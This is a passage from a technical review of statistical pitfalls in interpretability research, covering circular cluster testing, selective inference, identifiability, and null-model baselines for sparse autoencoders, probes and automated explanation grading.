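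The same thing happens in interpretability when researchers rank latents by a score and report the scores of the best ones. Suppose 1,000 latents all have a true score of 0.60, and measuring them on one random set of passages adds normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured score will be about 0.76, but that latent's expected score on a new set of passages is still 0.60. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated this "winner's curse" in *Inference conditional on selection*, using candidates with no real differences between them. A standard 90% confidence interval for the winner contained its true value in less than 1% of the simulated data sets.

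New data solves the problem in both examples because a participant's task doesn't depend on the scan, and a latent's true score doesn't depend on which passages the researcher drew. Clusters are harder to test because the labels come from the data.

### Two clusters from one bell curve

Suppose 200 points come from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so they contain no real groups. If an analyst runs k-means with two clusters, it places the boundary near 0, with about 100 points on each side. The positive half of the distribution has a mean of $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and the negative half has a mean of about −0.80, so the cluster means differ by about 1.6 standard deviations.

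Within each half, the standard deviation is only $\sqrt{1 - 2/\pi} \approx 0.60$. A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which gives

$$t \approx \frac{1.60}{0.60\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}}} \approx 19.$$

Researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as significant. A decision tree also seems to confirm the clusters, because one split at the boundary assigns every point correctly, for a fidelity of 1. Replacing each point with its cluster's average explains $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance. These scores are high even though the groups don't exist. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) explains that the clustering itself forces the groups to differ.

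Something similar could happen with the zebra classifier. Suppose the activations for striped patches vary smoothly from faint stripes to bold ones, with most patches somewhere in the middle. K-means with two clusters would split them into "faint stripes" and "bold stripes". The two clusters would look very different on any test, even though nothing in the network separates the patches where k-means divided them.

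### Why a test set is not enough

Testing the clusters on new data does not solve the problem, because the labelling rule generalises perfectly even though there are no groups. Suppose the analyst draws another 200 points from the same distribution and assigns each to the nearer of the two original cluster centres. The boundary is still near 0, so the new halves also differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and t is again about 19. The one-split tree still assigns every point correctly.

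In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated this with simulated sets of 100 points in two dimensions, again with no real groups. They clustered a training set, assigned each test point to a cluster according to its three nearest training points, and compared the clusters using only the test points. Over 2,000 simulations, a standard test found significant differences far too often. Each test point's cluster depended on its value, so the test data had again helped determine which groups to compare. Chen and Witten (2022) found the same problem with k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*.

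A test set shows whether an extraction procedure has memorised quirks of its training data, which is a good reason to use one when evaluating a surrogate tree or an SAE. But it can't show that the concepts are real if the procedure computes each concept label from the same activations used to compute the score.

Part of the problem is that 2 is the wrong threshold for t. With 200 points from a single normal distribution, t should be about 19 even though there are no groups. If half the points came from a normal distribution centred on −3 and half from one centred on 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, t would be about 42, well above that baseline. But the baseline depends on how the ungrouped data are distributed. Points spread evenly over an interval also have no groups, and splitting them in the middle gives a t of about 24.

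### Correcting for the search

Selective inference methods correct a statistical test for the search that led to it. Gao and colleagues calculate how often the averages of two clusters would differ by at least as much as observed if their true averages were the same, counting only data sets that would have produced those clusters. To do this, they move the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their centres and check at which distances the algorithm would still find them.

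In one of their examples, the cluster centres are 4 units apart, and the algorithm finds the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The corrected test therefore compares 4 only with distances of at least 2.8. An ordinary test also counts smaller distances, at which the algorithm would not have found these clusters, so 4 looks more surprising than it is. Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means by also requiring every intermediate step of the algorithm to assign the points as in the original run.

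Another method, data thinning, divides each value into two independent parts. For a normally distributed value $y$ with a known variance of 1, one can draw random noise $\zeta$ with mean 0 and variance 1/4 and calculate

$$y_{\text{select}} = \frac{y}{2} + \zeta, \qquad y_{\text{test}} = \frac{y}{2} - \zeta.$$

The parts add up to $y$, but they are independent because their covariance is $\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4} = 0$. In the bell-curve example, if the analyst clustered the points by $y_{\text{select}}$ and compared the clusters' averages of $y_{\text{test}}$, the averages would differ only by chance, so $t$ would usually be between −2 and 2. This works where the test set does not, because the values being tested played no part in assigning the labels.

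Thinning requires knowing how the values vary. Neufeld and colleagues tried it on gene measurements from 1,000 blood cells of one type, where a good test should find few differences between clusters. Thinning did better than an ordinary test but still produced too many small p-values, probably because the measurements did not follow the assumed distribution.

It is also unclear how well these corrections carry over to neural networks. The corrections treat each value as a true average plus noise and test whether the true averages differ. But a trained network normally produces the same activations every time it receives the same input, so there may be no noise to separate out. A patch with faint stripes produces different activations from one with bold stripes. Researchers want to know whether the network represents them as two kinds of thing or as points on a continuum, and a difference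 in averages doesn't settle that.

### Language models that explain and grade

The auto-interpretability score compares the scorer's predictions with a latent's actual activity, so the explainer and the scorer can't produce a high score just by agreeing on an explanation. But they may both interpret the explanation in a way that people don't.

Suppose a latent is active on legal contracts but not on wedding invitations, and the explainer describes it as "formal language". A scorer from the same family of models might apply that label only to contracts and so predict the latent's activity well. A person would probably apply it to the invitations too and predict less accurately. The high score would show that one model can pass information to another, but not that people would understand the explanation.

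The risk is greater when a language model only rates how convincing an explanation sounds, since the rating then doesn't depend on the latent's activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that natural-language explanations are particularly prone to confabulation, because endless plausible stories could account for any behaviour after the fact.

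How much shared language models inflate scores in practice is an empirical question. It is somewhat reassuring that a language model and people agreed in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, but that test used no written explanations. A more direct check would be to give the same explanations to people, or to a model from a different family, and measure how much worse their predictions are.

### Identifiability

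Even without any of these problems, several different explanations could get the same score. In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always imply different distributions of data, so that enough data would determine the parameters. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability. They define an interpretability task by a distribution $\mu$ of questions about a network, a set $E$ of allowed explanations, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. If $q(C)$ is the correct answer to question $q$ about the network $C$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, the expected error is

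$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D\big(q(C),\, S_e(q)\big)\,\big].$$

The task is identifiable if only one explanation in $E$ has the lowest expected error, ignoring irrelevant differences such as the order of the concepts.

For a surrogate tree, each question is what the network outputs for a given input. If $D$ is 0 when the tree agrees with the network and 1 when it doesn't, the expected error is one minus the fidelity. The two zebra trees that split on stripes and hooves in opposite orders both have an error of zero. The task is therefore not identifiable, and more photos would not change that.

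Méloux and colleagues argue that the most common tasks still aren't identifiable when researchers add questions about the inside of the network. One reason is that networks often contain redundant pathways. If pathways A and B can each produce the output without the other, an explanation that mentions only A can do as well as one that mentions only B. Which explanation a researcher finds may depend on incidental choices, such as the random seed used to train an SAE, and the two explanations may lead to different predictions on new inputs. Allowing a larger set of explanations also makes it easier to find one that fits by accident, and Méloux and colleagues found apparent traces of sentiment in a language model with random weights.

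The clearest evidence comes from networks small enough for researchers to check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR perfectly alone. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that treated every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and fitted its activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total, and most were incompatible with one another.

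They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. This test is much stricter than fidelity, but they still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

It is hard to know what this implies for large networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger and also do many more things, so their size may raise the number while their range of tasks lowers it.

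Some extraction problems have a unique answer under the right assumptions. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) consider activations that are exact sums of at most $s$ scaled directions from a dictionary. If all such sums occur and every set of $2s$ directions is linearly independent, unlimited data would determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. When $s = 1$, for example, every activation vector lies on one of several lines through the origin, and those lines are the dictionary. The usual model behind SAEs doesn't require linear independence, so it lacks this guarantee, although researchers can check for uniqueness after training.

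A unique answer can still be an artefact. With enough points from a normal distribution, k-means will put the boundary in almost the same place every time, even though the data contain no groups. Méloux and colleagues attribute most of the statistical problems in interpretability to a lack of identifiability. The k-means example suggests that optimising concepts for a score would still be a problem even if every task were identifiable.

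### The case for using the network's own concepts

Despite these problems, concepts from the network are the right thing to study, because faithfulness is a claim about the network. An external list can include only concepts that people thought of. If the zebra classifier relies on grass and the list contains only stripes, hooves and manes, a low score may show that something is missing but not what it is. An extraction method might find the grass.

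*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a concept can be a coherent, reusable unit of information in a network even if it has no natural description in human terms. Such a concept, like the unnamed zebra texture, would score badly against any list of human categories, but only because the list omits it.

External labels can also be ambiguous. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words would match the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well. Reading it as a "doctor" neuron suggests that the model infers gender from profession, while reading it as a "male" neuron suggests no bias. However carefully people labelled the original text, they would need examples of female doctors or men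 with other jobs to tell which reading is right.

Circularity also does less damage when the data have strong structure. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. Only 37% of the intervals contained the true value when there was no real difference, compared with 91% when the difference was strong. Intervals for the average value in a region chosen by a regression tree gave similar results, at 36% and 91%. In real data with two types of blood cell, clustering recovered the types almost perfectly. But it is hard to know whether a dataset has such strong structure. Neufeld and colleagues could confirm the clusters because another technique had already sorted the cells, which provided an external reference.

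Some researchers would say that concepts can be useful without being unique or even real. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a view of SAE latents as instruments for prediction and control, which doesn't require claiming that they are the network's true concepts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations can't be unique because they depend on the chosen level of detail.

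These are good reasons to look for concepts inside the network and to accept more than one description of it, but they don't make a circular score better evidence. Someone who treats latents as instruments still has to show that they predict or control something beyond the activations used to find them.

### Which claims a self-derived reference can support

Of the three claims a high score might seem to support, a self-derived reference is most useful for the claim that an explanation is faithful, but only in a limited sense. A surrogate tree that has high fidelity on held-out inputs and clearly beats a suitable baseline describes what the network does on inputs of that kind. This helps predict the network's outputs, but it doesn't show that the tree matches the network's internal computation or that the two agree on other kinds of input.

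Showing that concepts are meaningful to people requires evidence from people. The reference concepts can still come from the model itself, as they did when Ghorbani and colleagues asked participants to find the odd one out among images from ACE's clusters. But if k-means had split a continuum of stripes into two clusters, people would probably still recognise "faint stripes" and "bold stripes", so their success wouldn't show that the division exists in the network.

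A score against concepts extracted from the network can't establish that the network uses those concepts as units of computation. The extraction procedure may have created the divisions between them, and other sets of concepts may fit equally well. The extracted concepts are better seen as candidates. Researchers can test them with a measurement that the extraction didn't optimise and that the concepts could fail. For the "striped" cluster, they could predict how removing its direction from the activations will change the classifier's output, and then remove it to test the prediction.

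## Controls that need no known answer: random networks, random dictionaries and repeated runs

Researchers can check whether a score could have come out low by computing it on a null model, which contains no learned concepts. Examples are a network with random weights and a dictionary of random directions. If the null model scores about as well as the trained network, a high score is not evidence that the network learned anything. The comparison doesn't require a list of the network's true concepts, so researchers can make it for any network whose weights they have.

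### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a network's output. A network's weights encode what it learned, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a gradient-based explanation changes with the weights. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, either throughout or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after.

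Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Such a map might trace a zebra's stripes only because they have sharp edges, and it would look just as convincing for a classifier that had never seen a zebra.

The test images can also cause a method to fail this check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed. When an image contains a single object, the maps from trained and random networks presumably have little else to highlight. A method's result against a null model may therefore not carry over to other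 inputs.

### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the same kind of comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained a separate SAE on each layer they studied. They did this for five versions of each model:

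- The trained model.
- The model at "step 0", with the weights it had before any training.
- A model in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- The same, except that they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the matching output matrix.
- A noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

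Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE and then graded them, mainly by fuzzing.

On the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Detection scores were similar too, and the explained variance of the randomised versions was closer to the trained model's than to the control's. At 70 million parameters, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference.

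A random network can score this well because its activations still depend on which token it is reading. Suppose an activation vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ has only a few nonzero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse coefficients $z$ and a new dictionary $WD$. An SAE can therefore still find a latent for each common token. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models. Under the noise control, a token has no fixed vector, so there is nothing consistent to find.

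The latents fit this account. One latent from an untrained model activated on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis clubs, running shoes or medical simulators. Another, from a random model with trained embeddings, activated on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov".

To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

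$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

The entropy of a latent's activations across tokens is 0 if the latent is active on only one token and $\log 8$ if it is equally active on eight. In trained models, the average entropy rose from early layers to late ones. In randomised models it tended to stay low, and the latents with higher entropy usually had worse explanations. Only trained models had latents that were active on many tokens and still had good explanations. High entropy alone isn't a good sign, since it was consistently high in the noise control, where the explanations were useless.

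The average auto-interpretability score did not reflect this difference. On the model with 1 billion parameters, it was also similar for the standard SAEs and for SAEs with very small dictionaries and only four active latents, even though the small ones reconstructed the activations much worse.

Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that the high scores for random networks are correct, because those networks do represent token identity and the SAEs describe it accurately. This seems right, but it means that a high average score can come from information that was available without any training. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, had the broader title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

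### Evidence that trained networks score higher

Other comparisons have favoured trained networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that auto-interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer models, which fits the larger gap in small Pythia models. SAEs also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts are already rare and tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be.

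The most direct counter-evidence comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who ran their SAEBench metrics on SAEs for trained and random versions of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. SAEs for the trained model generally scored significantly higher, except on targeted probe perturbation, which removes the latents most relevant to one class and measures whether only that class's probe loses accuracy. They warn that the comparison may be misleading because probes on the random model were much less accurate to begin with. They also designed most of the metrics to compare SAEs on the same model.

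The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because several SAEBench metrics use external labels, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. A latent for the token "trainers" is easy to explain, but it would not do well at identifying positive reviews. The disagreement about auto-interpretability scores is harder to resolve, since both groups tested a Pythia model of the same size. The results of Heap and colleagues justify asking for a random-network baseline before treating any one score as evidence of learning, but they don't justify dismissing every SAE metric.

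### A significance test for probes

Probes can also find apparent concepts in random networks. Méloux and colleagues replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the directions along which these averages varied most correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than guessing. Presumably the averages still reflected which words a sentence contained, and words like "awful" are enough to predict sentiment fairly often.

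They propose a test that uses random networks as the baseline. The researcher chooses a measure of success, such as probe accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network ($T_{\text{obs}}$) and for $B$ randomised networks ($T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$). The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[\,T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\,]}{B + 1},$$

which is roughly the share of random networks that do at least as well. Méloux and colleagues used $B = 20$, so the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048. To reach the usual 5% threshold, the trained network has to beat all 20.

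On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but they didn't significantly beat the random networks on any layer. This doesn't prove that BERT's training taught it nothing about sentiment, because a single random network that happens to score well can produce this result, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. On parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes on the middle layers did significantly beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat guessing.

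In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which already contained some geographical information, so the test measured what the later layers had added. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations better than the random ones. If they had also randomised the embeddings, the test would have measured the effect of training as a whole. Researchers need to say which parts of a null model they randomised, because this determines what a significant result means.

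Méloux and colleagues consider passing the test a very low bar. Passing shows that training improved the score, but not that the network learned the concept in the label. For example, a network that had learned to recognise film genres might score higher than random networks on sentiment if critics in the sample preferred comedies to horror films.

### Random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Alongside each one they trained three restricted versions on the same data:

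- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values. The SAE can learn only when each latent is active and how strongly.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or higher. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- With a frozen encoder, random weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent. The SAE can learn only the activation threshold and the directions.

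The restricted versions did surprisingly well. The best of them scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.5 for chance. The other results, below, are for one type of SAE with an L0 of 160, averaged over three random seeds. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without changing others.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one latent) | Causal editing |
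|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise this by saying that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. It would be more accurate to say that the baselines came close. The two baseline scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did well on probing but was much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did well at editing but was worse at probing. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing and all 30 on explained variance.

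Some of the close results are also uninformative because the test had almost no range. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. That gap of about 0.04 is too small to separate good dictionaries from bad ones on that layer. The range was wider on the Gemma layer in the table, where two dictionaries with an explained variance near zero scored 0.40 and 0.42.

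### What the restricted dictionaries can still learn

An obvious objection is that none of these baselines is really random, since each one learns whatever the researchers didn't freeze. The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than it appears to have. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $r$ and 0.6 with $u$. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. A latent that has supposedly stayed near its random start can therefore be about 30 times as closely aligned with a useful direction as chance would make it.

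Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature's direction has almost no chance of falling within any latent's permitted range. This rules out a close match, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to do well on these tests. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity with $u$ to about 0.31. The sparse probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so freedom to move the directions doesn't explain most of the baseline's performance.

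The trained encoder probably explains more of the frozen-decoder SAE's high scores. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing depend on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. With the decoder frozen, the encoder can still learn to detect positive reviews or legal terms, so both scores stay high. Freezing the encoder is the better control for these two scores, and the frozen-encoder SAE did worse than the fully trained one. Its probing accuracy was 0.14 above chance, compared with 0.22 for the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

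Even so, 0.64 is high for latents whose activity patterns are largely random. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size. Among tens of thousands of random patterns, a few will track sentiment or profession reasonably well, and sparse probing picks the best one.

Researchers often find a latent that is active on, say, legal terms, and then treat its decoder direction as the model's direction for legal terms. A high auto-interpretability or probing score gives little support for doing so, because a decoder frozen at random directions scores nearly as well. Causal editing does use the directions, which would explain why the frozen decoder's score dropped from 0.72 to 0.55 on that test.

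Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing the SAE with the baselines on each metric separately.

### Graders that never read the explanation

Another control removes the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. The runs covered 500 latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small. In each run, a language model read an explanation and judged whether the marked tokens in short passages fitted it. Chen compared these judgements with a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked.

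The rule's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on correct and incorrect examples, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The rule works because the site cuts each 17-token passage around the point where the latent is most active. In 91.3% of the passages that activate a latent, the peak is on the middle token, and the marks almost always include it. In passages that don't activate the latent, the marks almost never include the middle token. A rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, because passages that don't activate the latent have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

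The site doesn't store which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the site's code. If the marks in the negative passages were instead placed uniformly at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880. The counting rule doesn't depend on the marks' positions.

Similar cues appeared in other tools. The current version of delphi, a widely used program for scoring latents, marks the same position in every negative passage, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. Delphi also showed the explainer 10 of the 50 passages it later used for testing, a case of double dipping. In OpenAI's older simulation data, the passages that activate a neuron most come first. A rule that predicts activity in the first five had a correlation of 0.227 with actual activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

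This evidence doesn't prove that language models use these cues. Chen found only 16 passages per grader in which the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the graders rarely followed the rule on those passages. Chen also didn't show that the cues change which latents rank highest. One grader's scores for 49 latents had a rank correlation of 0.73 between the original passages and new passages without the position cue. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the new passages were also longer and included a different mix of examples, so removing the cue may not explain the drop.

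Some indirect evidence also suggests that such cues don't explain Heap and colleagues' results. They used delphi too, so their noise control should have contained any cues from the marks. If the grader had relied on those cues, the control would have scored well above chance.

A better way to check whether a grader uses the explanation is to give it the wrong one. When Chen shuffled the explanations between latents, the same grader's score on the new passages fell from 0.331 to 0.013. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both graders were using the explanations. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can achieve on the same passages without the explanation. A grader's score of 0.838 is well above a baseline of 0.5 but below one of 0.979.

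### Agreement between random seeds

If an SAE finds the network's own features, training it again should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to match each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder's weights and once for the decoder's, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

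By this definition, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each for a small Pythia model shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced it. Latents that fired more often were generally more likely to be shared.

SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different dictionaries because many latents settle close to their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues monitored one SAE during training and found that explained variance had reached 0.82 after 10% of the steps, close to its final 0.86, while most of the latents' directions were still near their starting points.

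A latent that appears in only one SAE may still be correct. Paulo and Belrose found some with good explanations. One, for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a detection score of 0.865, though the latent it was matched with in the other SAE was almost unrelated (similarity 0.10). A network may also have more features than an SAE has latents. If a layer of Llama had about 437,000 features and each SAE found a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would share about 30% of their latents even if every latent was correct.

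Results from more seeds make this simple account unlikely, at least for Pythia. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in any other SAE, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would be missing from the other eight. Some of the latents that appeared only once may represent rare features that SAEs seldom learn, but many could be products of a particular run.

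Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. For two dictionaries with $n$ directions each, $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b_1, \dots, b_n$, they calculate

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_j \rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|},$$

where $M$ is a one-to-one pairing. This is the average similarity between partners under the best pairing. It reached about 0.80 for SAEs on language-model activations that keep a fixed number of latents active (called TopK SAEs). Where the similarity was high, explanations of the paired latents also tended to have similar meanings.

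The average similarity can be 0.80 even if many latents have no real partner. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38, the average would be 0.80, but Paulo and Belrose would count at most 70% as shared. The two papers also disagree about which SAEs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than those trained with the older sparsity penalty. Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs must agree if they reconstruct suitable data perfectly and meet a uniqueness condition like the one Squires and Ravikumar describe. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem doesn't establish whether TopK SAEs agree in practice.

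Song and colleagues also used artificial data with 16 known directions in eight dimensions to test whether agreement between seeds tracks correctness. TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for the older type, and agreement followed the same trend. But the best pairing of 16 random directions with 16 others in eight dimensions has an average similarity of roughly 0.6, so the older SAEs may have recovered almost none of the true directions. An agreement score of 0.63 between two of them would be equally uninformative. This baseline is much lower in a real layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but it still makes sense to report it.

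### Agreement between dictionary sizes

Even if two SAEs of the same size agreed perfectly, a larger one might divide the activations differently. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They showed that the dictionaries were incomplete by combining latents from different SAEs, a technique they call stitching. They also trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. Latents from a large SAE were often combinations of latents from a smaller one.

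An SAE's latents can change with the size of its dictionary, which is a problem for the claim that they are the units the network computes with. A large SAE for the zebra classifier might have separate latents for "thin black stripes" and "thick black stripes", while a smaller one has "black", "thin", "thick" and "stripes". Each dictionary could reappear whenever training was repeated with a new seed, so repeated runs would not show which one, if either, matched the network's units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size to suit the task or looking for another method of finding such units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating an SAE's latents as one valid decomposition among several.

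### Repeating the choice of a name

The name that a researcher gives a neuron or latent can also change from one set of inputs to the next. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one with replacement. For each neuron, they do the following:

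1. They draw $K$ new image sets from the original set, each of the same size. Some images appear several times in a new set and others not at all.
2. They run a naming method on each set. The method picks the concept from a fixed list that best matches the neuron's activity.
3. They count how often each concept wins, and add concepts to a set, most frequent first, until together they account for a chosen number of the $K$ runs.

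With $K = 100$ runs and a target of 95, a neuron whose winner is "striped" 80 times, "zebra" 16 times and "fence" 4 times would get the set {striped, zebra}. The set is more informative than "striped" alone because it shows how much the name depends on the images.

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to ResNet-50, an image classifier, with two naming methods. Network Dissection, which uses regions that people have labelled, gave more stable and concrete names. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text, gave more varied names, some as abstract as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

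They also prove two guarantees. The first limits how far the match between a neuron and any concept on the list can differ from its true value because of the choice of images. If the match is the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the error for every concept in a list $C$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.023. The bound covers the whole list at once, so it accounts for the winner's curse from picking the best concept. It doesn't make the measure a good one. If a neuron is active on 5% of images, a concept that never occurs agrees with it 95% of the time.

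The second guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the final set contains the right concept. If a set that accounts for 95 of 100 runs did not contain the right concept, at least 95 runs would have picked a wrong one, which is very unlikely if each run is usually right. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true match is better than every other concept's by some margin. It also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all reuse the same original images. If those images are unrepresentative, every run can be wrong in the same way.

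### Why agreement is not correctness

Repeated runs measure reliability, or how much a result depends on seeds, samples or other incidental choices. They can't detect an error that every run shares, such as k-means splitting a single bell curve into two groups. Two SAEs trained on a random network might also agree on latents for common tokens, so it would be useful to measure agreement on random networks before treating agreement as evidence that a trained network has learned something.

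SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random initialization. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that matched latents between SAEs for neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They later learned that every SAE in the collection used by the study had started from the same seed, and they think the positive results probably depend on this.

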